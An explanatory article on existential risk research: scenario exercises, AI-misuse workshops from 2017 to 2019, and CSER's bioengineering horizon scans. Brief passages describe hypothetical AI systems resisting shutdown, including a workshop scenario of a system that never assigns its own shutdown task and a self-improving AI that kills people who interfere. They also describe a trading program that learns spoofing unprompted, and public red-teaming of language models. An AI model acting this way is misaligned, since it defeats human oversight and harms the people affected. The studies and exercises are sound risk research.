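# Scenario exercises and strategies for reducing existential risk from emerging technologies

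## Existential risk, the centres that study it, and the kinds of scenario exercise

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Commonly cited examples include nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists have warned about some of these risks since the first atomic weapons. Since the early 2000s, a small academic field has developed to study them, with research centres, conferences and disputes over terms.

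Part of the field's work is scenario exercises, in which people either build a scenario or make decisions inside one. A scenario is a description of a possible, though not necessarily likely, course of events. For example, health officials might talk through the first week of an imaginary outbreak, or students might spend an afternoon playing the American president and the head of a Chinese technology company. Organisers hope that rehearsing a disaster will help people see earlier what might prevent it.

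### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations office on disaster risk, credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with coining the term "existential risk". In 2002 he defined it as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, humans could survive as a species and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for instance if civilisation collapsed and never recovered.

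A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Existential risks are the worst of these, and *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes them by whether recovery is possible. Sundaram and Mani count the Black Death among the very few events that may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, but it was a global catastrophe and not an existential one because later generations rebuilt. An equally deadly plague would have been both if the survivors could never have rebuilt.

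There is less agreement on how much harm makes a catastrophe "global". Bostrom and Milan Ćirković once proposed ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, and in 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues raised it to a quarter to distinguish catastrophes without historical precedent. A higher threshold leaves fewer past events to learn from. Sundaram and Mani put the deaths from Covid-19 at 7 million, with upper estimates of 20 million, so whether the pandemic meets the ten-million threshold depends on the estimate. It falls far short of ten per cent of today's population, which is more than 800 million people. The 1918 influenza also fell short of ten per cent, even on the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, or 5.4 per cent of the people then alive. Sundaram and Mani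 call the ten per cent threshold arbitrary but adopt it.

Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Era of Global Risk* that any account of "potential" rests on assumptions about which futures are desirable, and suggest that it might be best to treat extinction risk separately.

The odds also can't be calculated from past cases, since no existential catastrophe has happened. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that humanity faces about a one in six chance of one over the next century. The largest single source in his estimate is AI that is not aligned with human aims, at one in ten. Critics call such figures subjective, and Ord stresses how uncertain they are. Mani and the volcanologist Michael Cassidy put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as one in six, while Ord's figure for volcanoes is one in 10,000. The figures differ partly because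 they measure different things, since an eruption can threaten civilisation without ending humanity's prospects. Even an exact probability would not show how a disaster might unfold or where someone could stop it, so researchers use scenarios to study those questions.

### The centres

Worried scientists were the first to study existential risk, including the nuclear physicists whose successors still set the Doomsday Clock each year. Philosophers followed around 2000 and gave the field its vocabulary. Sundaram and Mani, who take this history from Beard and Torres, add a more recent wave of researchers from many disciplines who study how failures spread through connected systems. These researchers brought in scenario-building and the horizon scan, a structured search, usually by a panel of experts, for developments that could soon matter but have received little attention.

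The philosophers' main centre, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), opened at Oxford in 2005 and shut on 16 April 2024. It advised the British Parliament and the United Nations, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, and the Centre for the Governance of AI began there before becoming independent. According to FHI's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

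The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge in 2012, and it is still active. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in 2015. CSER's *About us* page lists four primary aims: to reduce the risk of human extinction or civilisational collapse, to study extreme risks, to develop countermeasures with academics, industry and policymakers, and to build a global community of people who study such risks. The centre belongs to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023. The political scientist S.M. Amadae has directed CSER since March 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sonja Amadae* page. In May 2026 she warned that a new nuclear arms race may be under way.

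According to the Longterm Wiki, Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre among others. FLI's *Our mission* states its aim as steering powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. FLI publishes, campaigns and gives grants, and in the spring of 2026 it was running a public campaign called Protect What's Human. Its *University of Cambridge* grant page lists $1 million for CSER and credits FLI's support with paying for a five-year director's post. Because the two organisations share a founder and FLI has funded CSER, neither's endorsement of the other is independent.

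RAND, an American research organisation, has a much longer history, which began with military planning after the Second World War. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI studies what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would mean for national security. AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. RAND still called the centre an initiative in February, when Mitre and Predd (2026) presented its work in a webinar, *The Geopolitics of AGI*. Joel Predd now directs the centre. Its staff say on RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page that they have run hundreds of simulations for officials, company leaders and academics.

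### From a warning to a strategy

A minister who reads that an engineered virus could kill a billion people still does not know which rule, contract or phone call would reduce the danger. RAND's researchers likewise call knowledge of the challenges from advanced AI "necessary but not sufficient" for confronting them. Rees describes a further obstacle in his preface to *The Era of Global Risk*: politicians prepare for floods and terrorist attacks, which happen within their borders and perhaps within their term, but have little incentive to prepare for a global threat that will probably arrive after they have left office.

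Getting from a warning to a strategy takes roughly five steps. A virus that escapes from a laboratory will do as an example.

1. Describe a path to disaster. A laboratory makes a flu virus spread more easily in order to study it. A technician catches it, feels fine, and infects people who then board flights. By the time doctors recognise a new disease, it has reached dozens of countries. Sick workers leave farms, ports and power stations short of staff, and food runs low even in places that the virus has barely touched. Governments fall. Whether the survivors can rebuild decides whether the catastrophe is existential.
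2. Find the decisions on that path. Somebody funded the experiment and somebody licensed the laboratory. Later a health ministry chose when to tell its neighbours, and governments with vaccine factories chose whether to share.
3. List what could be done at each decision. The funder could refuse the experiment. The regulator could make the laboratory insure itself against an escape, so that carelessness costs money. Hospitals could test routinely for unknown infections, and governments could keep vaccine factories on standby.
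4. Test those options by changing the story. Stricter inspections of licensed laboratories help a great deal if the virus escapes by accident, and hardly at all if a terrorist group makes it in secret. Early detection helps in both cases. It may be a robust option, meaning a policy that does acceptably well in every scenario considered, even if it is best in none.
5. Name who must act. "The international community should improve detection" names nobody. "The health ministry should pay twenty hospitals to run the tests, starting next year" does.

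The last step, identifying who is responsible, is often the hardest. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the main international forum on deliberate biological harm, but not on accidental escapes. Sundaram and Mani find that responsibility for smaller catastrophes lies largely with individual states, through instruments such as national pandemic plans, and they doubt that existing governance considers outcomes as extreme as global catastrophe. They think it is almost impossible to say with certainty who would be responsible for the worst cases.

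How a catastrophe begins also matters, because the same hazard can lead to extinction by different paths. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes two nuclear wars. In the first, a faulty warning system leads a country to launch its missiles, smoke darkens the sky, harvests fail and humanity dies out. In the second, a conventional war escalates to a nuclear one. Some people survive but never regain an advanced civilisation, and a later disaster that such a civilisation could easily have averted kills them. Better warning systems address the first path but do little about the second, where peace negotiations and preserving industrial knowledge matter more.

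Even a well-chosen measure can fail because no one carries it out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give free-riding as one reason, since each country would prefer that others pay. They also ask organisations to ensure that warnings about new risks reach decision-makers.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort the many possible measures against human extinction into three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response keeps one that has started from becoming a severe global catastrophe. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending the species, whether by killing everyone or by making long-term survival impossible.

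In the escaped virus scenario, refusing the experiment is prevention. Hospital tests and standby vaccine factories belong to response because they are used after the first infections, even though governments must pay for them years ahead. Food stores and self-sufficient refuges add resilience.

An extinction risk has to get through all three layers, which gives a simple formula for its probability:

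p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe causes extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 10 per cent, g is 20 per cent and e is 1 per cent. Then p is 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. Halving any of the three numbers halves p. Taking five percentage points off c would halve p, while taking five points off g would cut it by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ask which of the three they can halve most often with the money available.

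Sometimes one layer is not worth funding. A large asteroid impact would cause worldwide damage almost at once, so g is close to 100 per cent and very hard to lower, and the money should go into finding and deflecting asteroids and into securing food. Where all three layers have a fair chance of working, the cheap measures in any one of them eventually run out, and money then does more in another layer. A large budget should therefore cover all three, though a small one may run out before it is worth funding a second layer.

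The formula is hard to use because a single measure can push two of the factors in opposite directions. Travel restrictions, for example, slow a pandemic but may also slow the research that would make the disease survivable. The scheme also covers only extinction, not other ways humanity could permanently lose its potential. And some events, such as a regional war that sours relations between governments, weaken every layer without threatening extinction themselves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights to the one where they collided that the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off were out of use.

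Resilience looks weakest against threats that can plan. People in a remote refuge may outlast a virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider an AI system that improves itself rapidly and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such a system could anticipate where survivors would go, so protection depends more on prevention and on responding in the short time available.

### Kinds of scenario exercise

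Wargames are the oldest kind of scenario exercise. Prussian officers developed them in the late eighteenth century to teach strategy without casualties, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020). Two teams fought over a territory on a board. Later designers added diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyberattacks.

In scenario planning, a group writes several different, plausible futures and asks how its plans would fare in each. This doesn't require opposing teams. Herman Kahn and other strategists at RAND pioneered the approach in the 1960s. Its most famous success was at the oil company Shell, which used scenarios to come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors, according to Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. The story made the method popular in business,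 helped by two 1985 articles by Pierre Wack, who had led the work at Shell. But one company's success in one crisis is weak evidence for the method, and firms whose scenarios missed the crisis had less reason to write about them.

In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss and decide how to respond to an unfolding crisis, usually over a few hours. The organisers often fix the main events beforehand, so a virus, for example, spreads on schedule whatever the players decide. A decision game is shorter and takes an hour or two. Participants read a prompt, answer questions about what they would do, and explain their reasoning.

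Role-play games give players more control over the story. Players act for governments, companies or other bodies, and their choices shape what happens next. Deciding what each choice leads to is called adjudication. In a small game, the person running the exercise, called the facilitator, usually does this and may use judgement, fixed rules or dice. The result therefore depends partly on the facilitator's beliefs about the world.

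Full-scale wargames last for days and sometimes more than a week. They take from a few months to over a year to prepare, and they need note-takers, several facilitators and often a "white cell", a group whose only job is to adjudicate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider them the best games for very complex interactions, though these games take up a lot of experts' time. In practice, the boundaries between types of exercise are loose. Three researchers presented an early version of Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, as role play and later described it as a tabletop exercise.

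### When to use role play, and what for

Role play costs more effort than a written scenario, so it should offer something that writing cannot. Avin and colleagues take three conditions for its use from Edward Parson, who set them out in 1996:

- The important outcomes depend on decisions that several parties make in reaction to one another.
- The range of choices open to them is ambiguous or poorly known.
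- Many complex organisations may have to work together.

A single expert will struggle to think through such a situation, because each party's move changes what the others want to do. Avin and colleagues add two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong. The first is that large changes should be expected, since a forecaster can predict small ones by extending past trends. The second is that the decision-makers should be in conflict, because opposition pushes players towards moves that nobody would have scripted.

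A race between American and Chinese companies to build AGI meets all five conditions, but the escaped virus only partly meets them. During the first days, the laboratory, the hospital and the health ministry mostly want the same thing, so a tabletop exercise would be enough to test whether they know whom to call. Once countries start to compete for scarce vaccine, their interests conflict and role play is worth the effort. Experiments on the accuracy of role play can test whether the players' choices then resemble those of real governments.

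Organisers also have to decide what they want to learn. A 2020 review by Bartels, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, distinguishes four types of policy game. System exploration games show how experts think a problem works and may develop. If virologists and port managers played through the outbreak together, they might discover they disagree about when the ports would close. Alternative conditions games compare players' decisions under different circumstances, for example by running the vaccine shortage once with a sharing agreement and once without. In innovation games, players look for options that break with current practice. Evaluation games measure players' actions against a standard, such as whether the ministry warned its neighbours within a day.

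These types of exercise suit different steps between warning and strategy. System exploration helps describe the path to disaster, innovation adds options, and the other two are used for testing. None of them by itself makes anyone responsible for acting after the exercise ends.

All four types also depend on a record of what the players did and why, because policymakers who were not in the room can rely only on that record. A teaching game can work without one if the players leave understanding the problem better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising primarily for teaching, though they have also drawn findings about AI strategy from the games they ran.

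## Expert workshops on harmful uses of AI, 2017 to 2019

Researchers on AI and existential risk met three times to imagine how AI could cause harm and to look for ways of preventing it. The first meeting was in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, and the second was at Arizona State University from 24 to 26 February. The third was a one-day strategy session at an FLI meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2019.

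### Red and blue teams in Arizona

Three people organised the Arizona workshop: Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research lab in Redmond; Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who ran the university's Origins Project; and Jaan Tallinn of CSER and FLI. Tallinn and Elon Musk paid for it. About 40 scientists, cybersecurity experts and policy specialists attended, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished.

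The format came from computer security, where a red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The red team works within limits that prevent lasting damage, and a blue team may respond. In Arizona, the teams held discussions instead of attacking real systems. The red team argued about how a harm could come about and persist, and the blue team about how to stop it.

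Participants had homework. They could submit worst-case scenarios, which had to take place five to 25 years ahead and use technology that existed or looked possible. Bloomberg described the chosen entries as winners whose authors led the discussions, but the selection was less of a contest than that suggests. In an email to participants, *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop* (Krauss, 2017), the organisers explained that they had pooled the submissions with other ideas, including their own, into six areas:

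- financial markets
- democracy, information and identity
- war and peace
- cybersecurity
- AI systems whose goals have unintended side effects
- slow changes to society

The workshop's scenario booklet, the ASU Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), credits Horvitz and Musk with contributing to the war scenario, so an organiser and a funder also helped set the agenda.

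Some scenarios involved no attacker. In one, engineers at a technology company let a learning system assign computing tasks to machines. After a routine change of settings, the system starts giving itself more and more computing power. The engineers send it a task that would shut it down, but it never assigns that task to a machine. In another, doctors and patients come to rely on an AI adviser. By 2050 most people live longer and happier lives, but nobody can see how the system reaches its decisions, and few people still question them.

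For each scenario, the organisers appointed a chair, a red group and a blue group, with four or five people in each group. The red group had to make the harm more severe, longer-lasting or harder to address. The blue group had to make it less likely or less severe, and suggest what evidence might give early warning. Participants generally worked on two topics, and some changed sides between them. John Launchbury, who directed an office at the American military research agency DARPA, was in the blue group for the war scenario and the red group for the cybersecurity scenario.

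The groups prepared in half-hour meetings on the Friday. Each scenario then had an 85-minute main session, in which the chair spoke for 10 minutes, the blue panel and then the red panel spoke for 15 minutes each, and everyone joined a 45-minute discussion. No time was scheduled for adjudication. In the cybersecurity session, the blue team argued that an advanced AI attack would need so much computing power and communication that defenders would notice it. The red team thought attackers could easily hide behind innocent-looking activity. Launchbury, who had been on the red team, told Bloomberg that the defenders had not done well.

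### The stock-market scenario

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed the financial scenario and chaired its session. By 2017 financial markets ran almost entirely over electronic networks, and trading firms had strong reasons to automate decisions because humans were slow. Traders already manipulated prices by hand, for example by spoofing, which means placing orders they never intend to carry out so that others misjudge the market. In Wellman's scenario, AI makes manipulation faster and more effective, attacks many markets at once, and adapts to evade known detection methods. In the worst case, markets stop performing their basic economic functions.

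The red team consisted of Tallinn, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, the computer scientist Randy Bryant and the law professor Gary Marchant. The scenario already included two ways for them to make the harm worse: simultaneous attacks and the ability to adapt. The blue team, which included the computer scientist Michael Littman and the physicist Frank Wilczek, suggested treating manipulators like malware and recognising them from a database of known tricks. Wellman thought this could be useful in finance. Bloomberg reported no reply from the red team, which could have objected that the database would miss new tricks and that the attacker in the scenario keeps changing its methods.

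Later experiments in simulated markets tested parts of this exchange. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises work from 2020 in which Wellman and a colleague, Wang, tested a spoofer against progressively better detectors. The spoofer could adapt to evade them, but its spoofing became less effective. Detection may therefore limit the damage even when it fails to catch anyone, at least until someone develops a more sophisticated form of spoofing.

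Other simulations raise a problem that the blue team's proposal did not address. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a trading program that was told only to make a profit and discovered spoofing on its own, so long as it could place and cancel orders. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) points out that existing market rules assume human intent and accountability, which would make such a case awkward for regulators. When and how this kind of manipulation arises is still an open question.

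The workshop produced little published material. Krauss told Bloomberg that the Origins Project planned to publish material from the closed sessions and might hold further workshops on one or two of the scenarios. CSER posted a short account with two main lessons, that researchers should explore the overlap between AI safety and cybersecurity and that there was scope for new regulation in areas such as automated finance and healthcare. The account did not name a regulator or propose a rule. The booklet is now public through unofficial copies of a US Justice Department document release. It contains the scenarios and discussion questions but not the teams' answers.

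The following year the Origins Project lost its director, Krauss, and its name was dropped. The State Press' *ASU's Origins Project to move under Interplanetary Initiative* (2018) reported that Arizona State University concluded in July 2018 that Krauss had violated its sexual misconduct policy. The project moved into a programme whose goal was "building the future of humans in space", according to ASU News' *Origins Project will be transitioned into ASU's Interplanetary Initiative* (2018), so any further workshops on AI would have needed a new host.

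### The Oxford workshop and its report

The Oxford meeting is much better documented. Brundage, then at FHI, and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it under the title "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and groups then discussed possible attacks, followed by possible defences. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that the subject needed a research agenda and voted on which measures looked useful and tractable.

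Writing it up took another year. The chairs and their co-authors did further research and sent a draft to everyone who had attended and to outside experts. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), has 26 authors, and a grant from FLI helped fund it.

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm from technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. They left out races in which competing developers neglect safety, though they called such threats real and urgent. Most of the harms they describe fall well short of a global catastrophe, so their report is relevant to existential risk mainly as a model of how to prepare for misuse.

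*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* divides the threats into three domains. In digital security, AI can do the skilled work in a cyberattack, so attackers no longer have to choose between reaching many victims and deceiving each one well. Physical security concerns attacks that use drones and other machines, or that interfere with them. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked recordings, which the authors thought most worrying in authoritarian states. Across all three domains, they expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, and so available to more people, and to make new kinds of attack possible. They also expected attacks to become more precise and harder to trace.

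"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the relevant people when they foresee harmful applications. The field should adopt proven practices from areas such as computer security. The discussion should include more kinds of people, such as members of civil society and national security experts.

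The first two responded to a worry at the workshop that policymakers who did not understand the technology might write bad rules, and that researchers might avoid the subject in case it damaged their field's reputation or brought regulation early. The workshop could do little about policymakers' lack of understanding, because none of the 36 people on its attendance list had a government affiliation.

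Red teaming has spread the most visibly of the practices the authors wanted to import. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events to examine how people are adapting it to generative AI. In 2024, 457 people enrolled in a public red-teaming event held in collaboration with NIST, the American standards agency, where testers tried to make three language models break their safety rules. Brundage and colleagues asked in 2018 who should be responsible for such tests, and *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* still treats the choice of participants as unsettled.

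Researchers have followed the second recommendation less consistently. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it in stages over the rest of the year. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the report, worked there, and Brundage had recently joined him. Brundage and colleagues had also raised the possibility of "central access", in which customers use a model over the internet without receiving a copy. Many leading companies now work this way, though they also have a commercial reason to. Other developers still publish models for anyone to download.

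There is at least evidence that the people needed for cooperation between officials and researchers, and for a wider discussion, have met. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists staff of Singapore's media and technology regulator, a Chinese research academy for information technology, Alibaba and Anthropic, as well as academics and Tallinn. The list does not show whether any policy changed as a result.

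It is hard to say how much of this the report caused. Security specialists had used red teams for years, and public alarm about language models would probably have brought the technique to AI anyway. The recommendations are also so general that almost any later cooperation could count as following them. The authors said they wanted to identify subjects for investigation and avoided highly specific proposals that might not prove viable. Some of the report's influence may have come through its authors' careers, since Clark and Dario Amodei, another author, later helped found Anthropic.

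### The strategy session in Puerto Rico

FLI's Beneficial AGI meeting in January 2019 looked further ahead than the Oxford report had. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) lists a one-day strategy session on 4 January, chaired by FLI's Anthony Aguirre. Avin opened with a talk on AGI scenarios, and a panel discussed which ingredients of a scenario were most likely. Participants then had an hour to work through scenarios in groups and 40 minutes to report back. In the afternoon, panels looked for action items, with half an hour for new institutions and another half hour for laws, standards and agreements.

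FLI's policy specialist Jessica Cussins presented the results to the main conference the next day. According to her slides, *Strategy Workshop Summary* (Cussins), one question participants considered was what advice they would give "Bob", the head of a company trying to build AGI. They also took part in a role play about probable, possible and surprising futures. They were frustrated by how few tools they felt they had, even in positions of seemingly great power, and by poor coordination between sectors and sometimes within a single group, which made it harder to act decisively.

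They also saw two opportunities. Setting up channels for monitoring and communication made players better able to act, and global players had an incentive to cooperate because they wanted to benefit from the technology and prevent catastrophes.

Role play can reveal problems like the first frustration that a written scenario might miss. A player who has to make decisions as the apparently powerful head of an AGI company may discover how few useful moves there are. But the players may also have felt powerless because they had about an hour, an unfamiliar job and none of a real executive's staff. The slides do not record who played which role or what they tried, so an outsider cannot tell the two explanations apart. Repeated games such as Intelligence Rising, which Avin helped to develop, are better suited to separating them because organisers can see whether the same difficulty keeps appearing.

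Cussins listed ten action items:

1. Hold targeted conferences.
2. Create anonymous markets for whistleblowing.
3. Establish new stories about AI in the media.
4. Find credible ways for AI organisations to signal trust.
5. Agree on one framework for the social responsibility of AI, with progress that people can track.
6. Make it easier to use machine learning in social science and civic technology.
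7. Set up a system of governance that uses private regulators.
8. Identify early successes in AI policy that would carry over to more advanced systems.
9. Document the impact and performance of machine-learning models better.
10. Build on what AI policies around the world already have in common.

FLI could act on the first item itself, and soon did. Its events list includes an FLI summit on steering the future of AI, in California from 28 to 31 March 2019. FLI announced the summit less than three weeks after the Puerto Rico meeting ended, so planning may well have started earlier.

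Better documentation, the ninth item, has become common practice. Researchers at Google proposed "model cards" in 2018, before the Puerto Rico participants backed better documentation. Model cards are short documents describing what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Leading AI companies now publish much longer documents of this kind with their major models.

The seventh action item was private regulators. Under this arrangement, a government sets the results it wants and licenses private bodies to make sure companies achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who spoke on the session's panel about laws and standards, had argued for private regulation before the meeting, and she developed the idea for AI with Clark later in 2019. The action item did not specify which government should try it or which companies it should cover.

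On the last morning, everyone at the conference voted electronically on how to rank the action items. Gronlund's account lists the vote in the schedule but doesn't include the result.

### Owners and follow-up

The ideas that developed most after these meetings tended to be ones that participants were already working on. Wellman had written about the ethics of automated trading before he went to Arizona, and he continued to study manipulation afterwards. Hadfield likewise worked on private regulation both before and after. A workshop offers such people criticism and perhaps new collaborators. When nobody is already working on an idea, its progress depends on what the organisers do next. The Oxford chairs had a research agenda to write and a grant to support the work, while the Arizona plans depended heavily on one project and its director.

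A funder can partly address this problem by funding a project that continues after the meeting. FLI supported a series of meetings that contributed to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which lists Yong-Bee Lim as project lead. This makes someone responsible for the research, but a government still has to adopt any resulting policy.

Some organisers mainly want to get people talking, so it would be unfair to judge every workshop by the policies that followed. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper on a similar workshop at the Foresight Institute, Duettmann (2017) explains that the main aim was dialogue and cooperation rather than consensus. Peter Huang, who took part in a simulation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, called such workshops valuable as "a starting point" for thinking about crises.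 He also said that no plan existed for any of the emergencies he had just rehearsed.

Brundage and colleagues give two examples of single conferences that changed practice. A 1968 NATO conference in Garmisch, Germany, built agreement about the dangers of unreliable software and sketched remedies, many of which are now standard in software engineering. At Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists backed a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA and began research on containing the organisms. These successes are hand-picked, but they show that it helps when participants control the work being discussed. Many of the people at Asilomar ran the experiments and could stop them. Horvitz and Amodei could change some of what their own organisations did, but nobody at the AI workshops could order a stock exchange to install a detector or a government to license private regulators.

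The three meetings also drew on a small group of people. Avin, Brundage, Tallinn and CSER's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took part in all of them, and Amodei attended both meetings in 2017. This overlap helped ideas spread between the meetings, and Brundage and colleagues cite the Arizona workshop as a related effort in red teaming. But because of the overlap, when two of the meetings reached similar conclusions, the second only weakly confirmed the first.

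## Horizon scans and branching stories at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The meetings in Arizona, Oxford and Puerto Rico relied on open discussion, where one senior or confident speaker can influence the whole group. CSER has also used two methods in which people contribute privately before they hear from the others. In a horizon scan, experts cut a long list of possible developments down to a short one. In ParEvo, a web-based method, a group writes many futures at once as branches of one story.

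### Two scans of biological engineering

CSER researchers led two scans of biological engineering, the application of engineering methods to living things. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes the first. The scan's 27 participants all worked in Britain or the United States, and each sent in two to five short summaries of issues that might matter globally. The organisers gave an example of the right breadth to keep the issues comparable. "Dual-use research", meaning research that can help or harm, was too broad, while a single American symposium on pausing gain-of-function experiments, which give microbes new abilities, was too narrow. The changing regulation of such experiments was about right.

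Merging duplicates left 70 issues. Participants privately scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for how well it suited a horizon scan, and noted whether they had already heard of it. A suitable issue was plausible, new, and likely to have a large effect on society within roughly 20 years.

Some people give high marks to everything, so the organisers converted each score to a z-score:

z = (score − that person's average score) ÷ that person's standard deviation

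The standard deviation measures how spread out a person's scores are. Suppose one expert's scores average 700 and another's average 300, both with a standard deviation of 100. An 800 from the generous expert and a 400 from the strict one both become a z-score of 1, so they count equally.

The organisers ranked the issues by average z-score and kept 34, including two that would otherwise have been eliminated but that participants chose to keep. Two or three people then researched each issue, usually without being experts in it or having proposed it. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the participants discussed the issues and scored them again in private. The 20 highest-scoring issues made the list, after some manual adjustments. For example, participants voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which they considered outside biological engineering. The procedure is a form of the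 Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, learn what others think, and answer again.

Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, repeated the process with 38 people from six continents, half of whom had taken part in the earlier scan. They cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. To make it harder for the group to settle on the obvious, they required whoever had proposed an issue to stay silent until at least three others had spoken. They also had two secret devil's advocates propose more speculative issues during collection, and two others secretly argue against the prevailing view at the workshop.

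Four of the nine issues from the devil's advocates (44 per cent) reached the final list, compared with 24 per cent of all 83 issues, though nine is a small number to draw conclusions from. The nine were only slightly less familiar than issues overall. On average, 68 per cent of participants had heard of them, compared with 70 per cent for all issues.

The discussion mattered more, since eleven of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop, including four of the eventual top five. Kemp and colleagues see this as a sign that deliberation was effective. Participants did change their scores, but that doesn't mean the new scores were better. Part of the change may reflect attendance, since 13 of the 38 participants could not come, including those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia.

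### What made the lists, and what the experts left out

Each paper groups its 20 issues by whether they would become most relevant within five years, in five to ten years, or later. Neither paper ranks the issues, because their scores were so close.

One issue on the 2017 list was "platform technologies" for pandemics. Developers usually design tests and treatments for one disease at a time. A platform is a reusable system that they can adapt quickly to a new disease. For example, they could insert a piece of a new virus into a standard vaccine design. Wintle and colleagues estimated that such platforms were more than ten years away. They also warned that a platform would do little for people without basic health care, and that politics and cost could obstruct distribution.

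The 2020 list also placed the malicious use of advanced neurochemistry more than ten years away. Cold War research into chemicals that attack the nervous system produced only sedatives, because scientists knew too little about the brain. Kemp and colleagues thought better neuroscience could change this. A government might use the resulting drugs to make its population more submissive, or police might adopt them as a non-lethal weapon. Routine police use could weaken the taboo against chemical weapons in war.

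The neurochemistry issue is plainly relevant to existential risk, since a permanently drugged and obedient population could be a catastrophe even if nobody died. Many items on both lists are not, including better crops, personalised medicine and plants that clean polluted soil. Wintle and colleagues stress that they did not choose the most important issues. They dropped some for being too well known, such as the extreme danger from small groups with malicious intent and growing access to resources, and others for being too improbable or too far off. A reader who took the list as a ranking of dangers would therefore miss some of the worst ones. Kemp and colleagues suggest a future scan devoted to catastrophic risks.

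The experts also agreed less than a single list implies. Wintle and colleagues measured agreement in the first round with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.15. They call this agreement substantial, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is low on that scale. The median correlation between pairs of participants was only 0.11. Averaging many scores gives a steadier result than any one person's ranking, and discussion may have brought people closer, but a different panel of equally qualified people would probably have chosen a somewhat different 20.

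How far ahead the panels were looking is also debatable. *Trouble on the horizon*, a 2024 article on biological invasions, argues that researchers often misuse the term "horizon scanning" and that a survey of hot topics does not qualify. On average, about 69 per cent of participants in the 2020 scan had already heard of each issue on the final list. But specialists are likely to have heard of such issues, and one that most of them know can still be new to a health minister.

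### Have the predictions held up?

Nobody seems to have checked either list systematically. The closest thing to a check is a paragraph by Kemp and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2017 scan. They describe developments in four of that scan's 20 issues. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in November 2018 the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited, although Kemp and colleagues date the announcement to late 2019. Researchers increased the biomass of crops in the field by about 20 per cent by improving photosynthesis. American military funding for biological engineering remained substantial. Many of the Covid-19 vaccines then in testing came from platforms built for other diseases.

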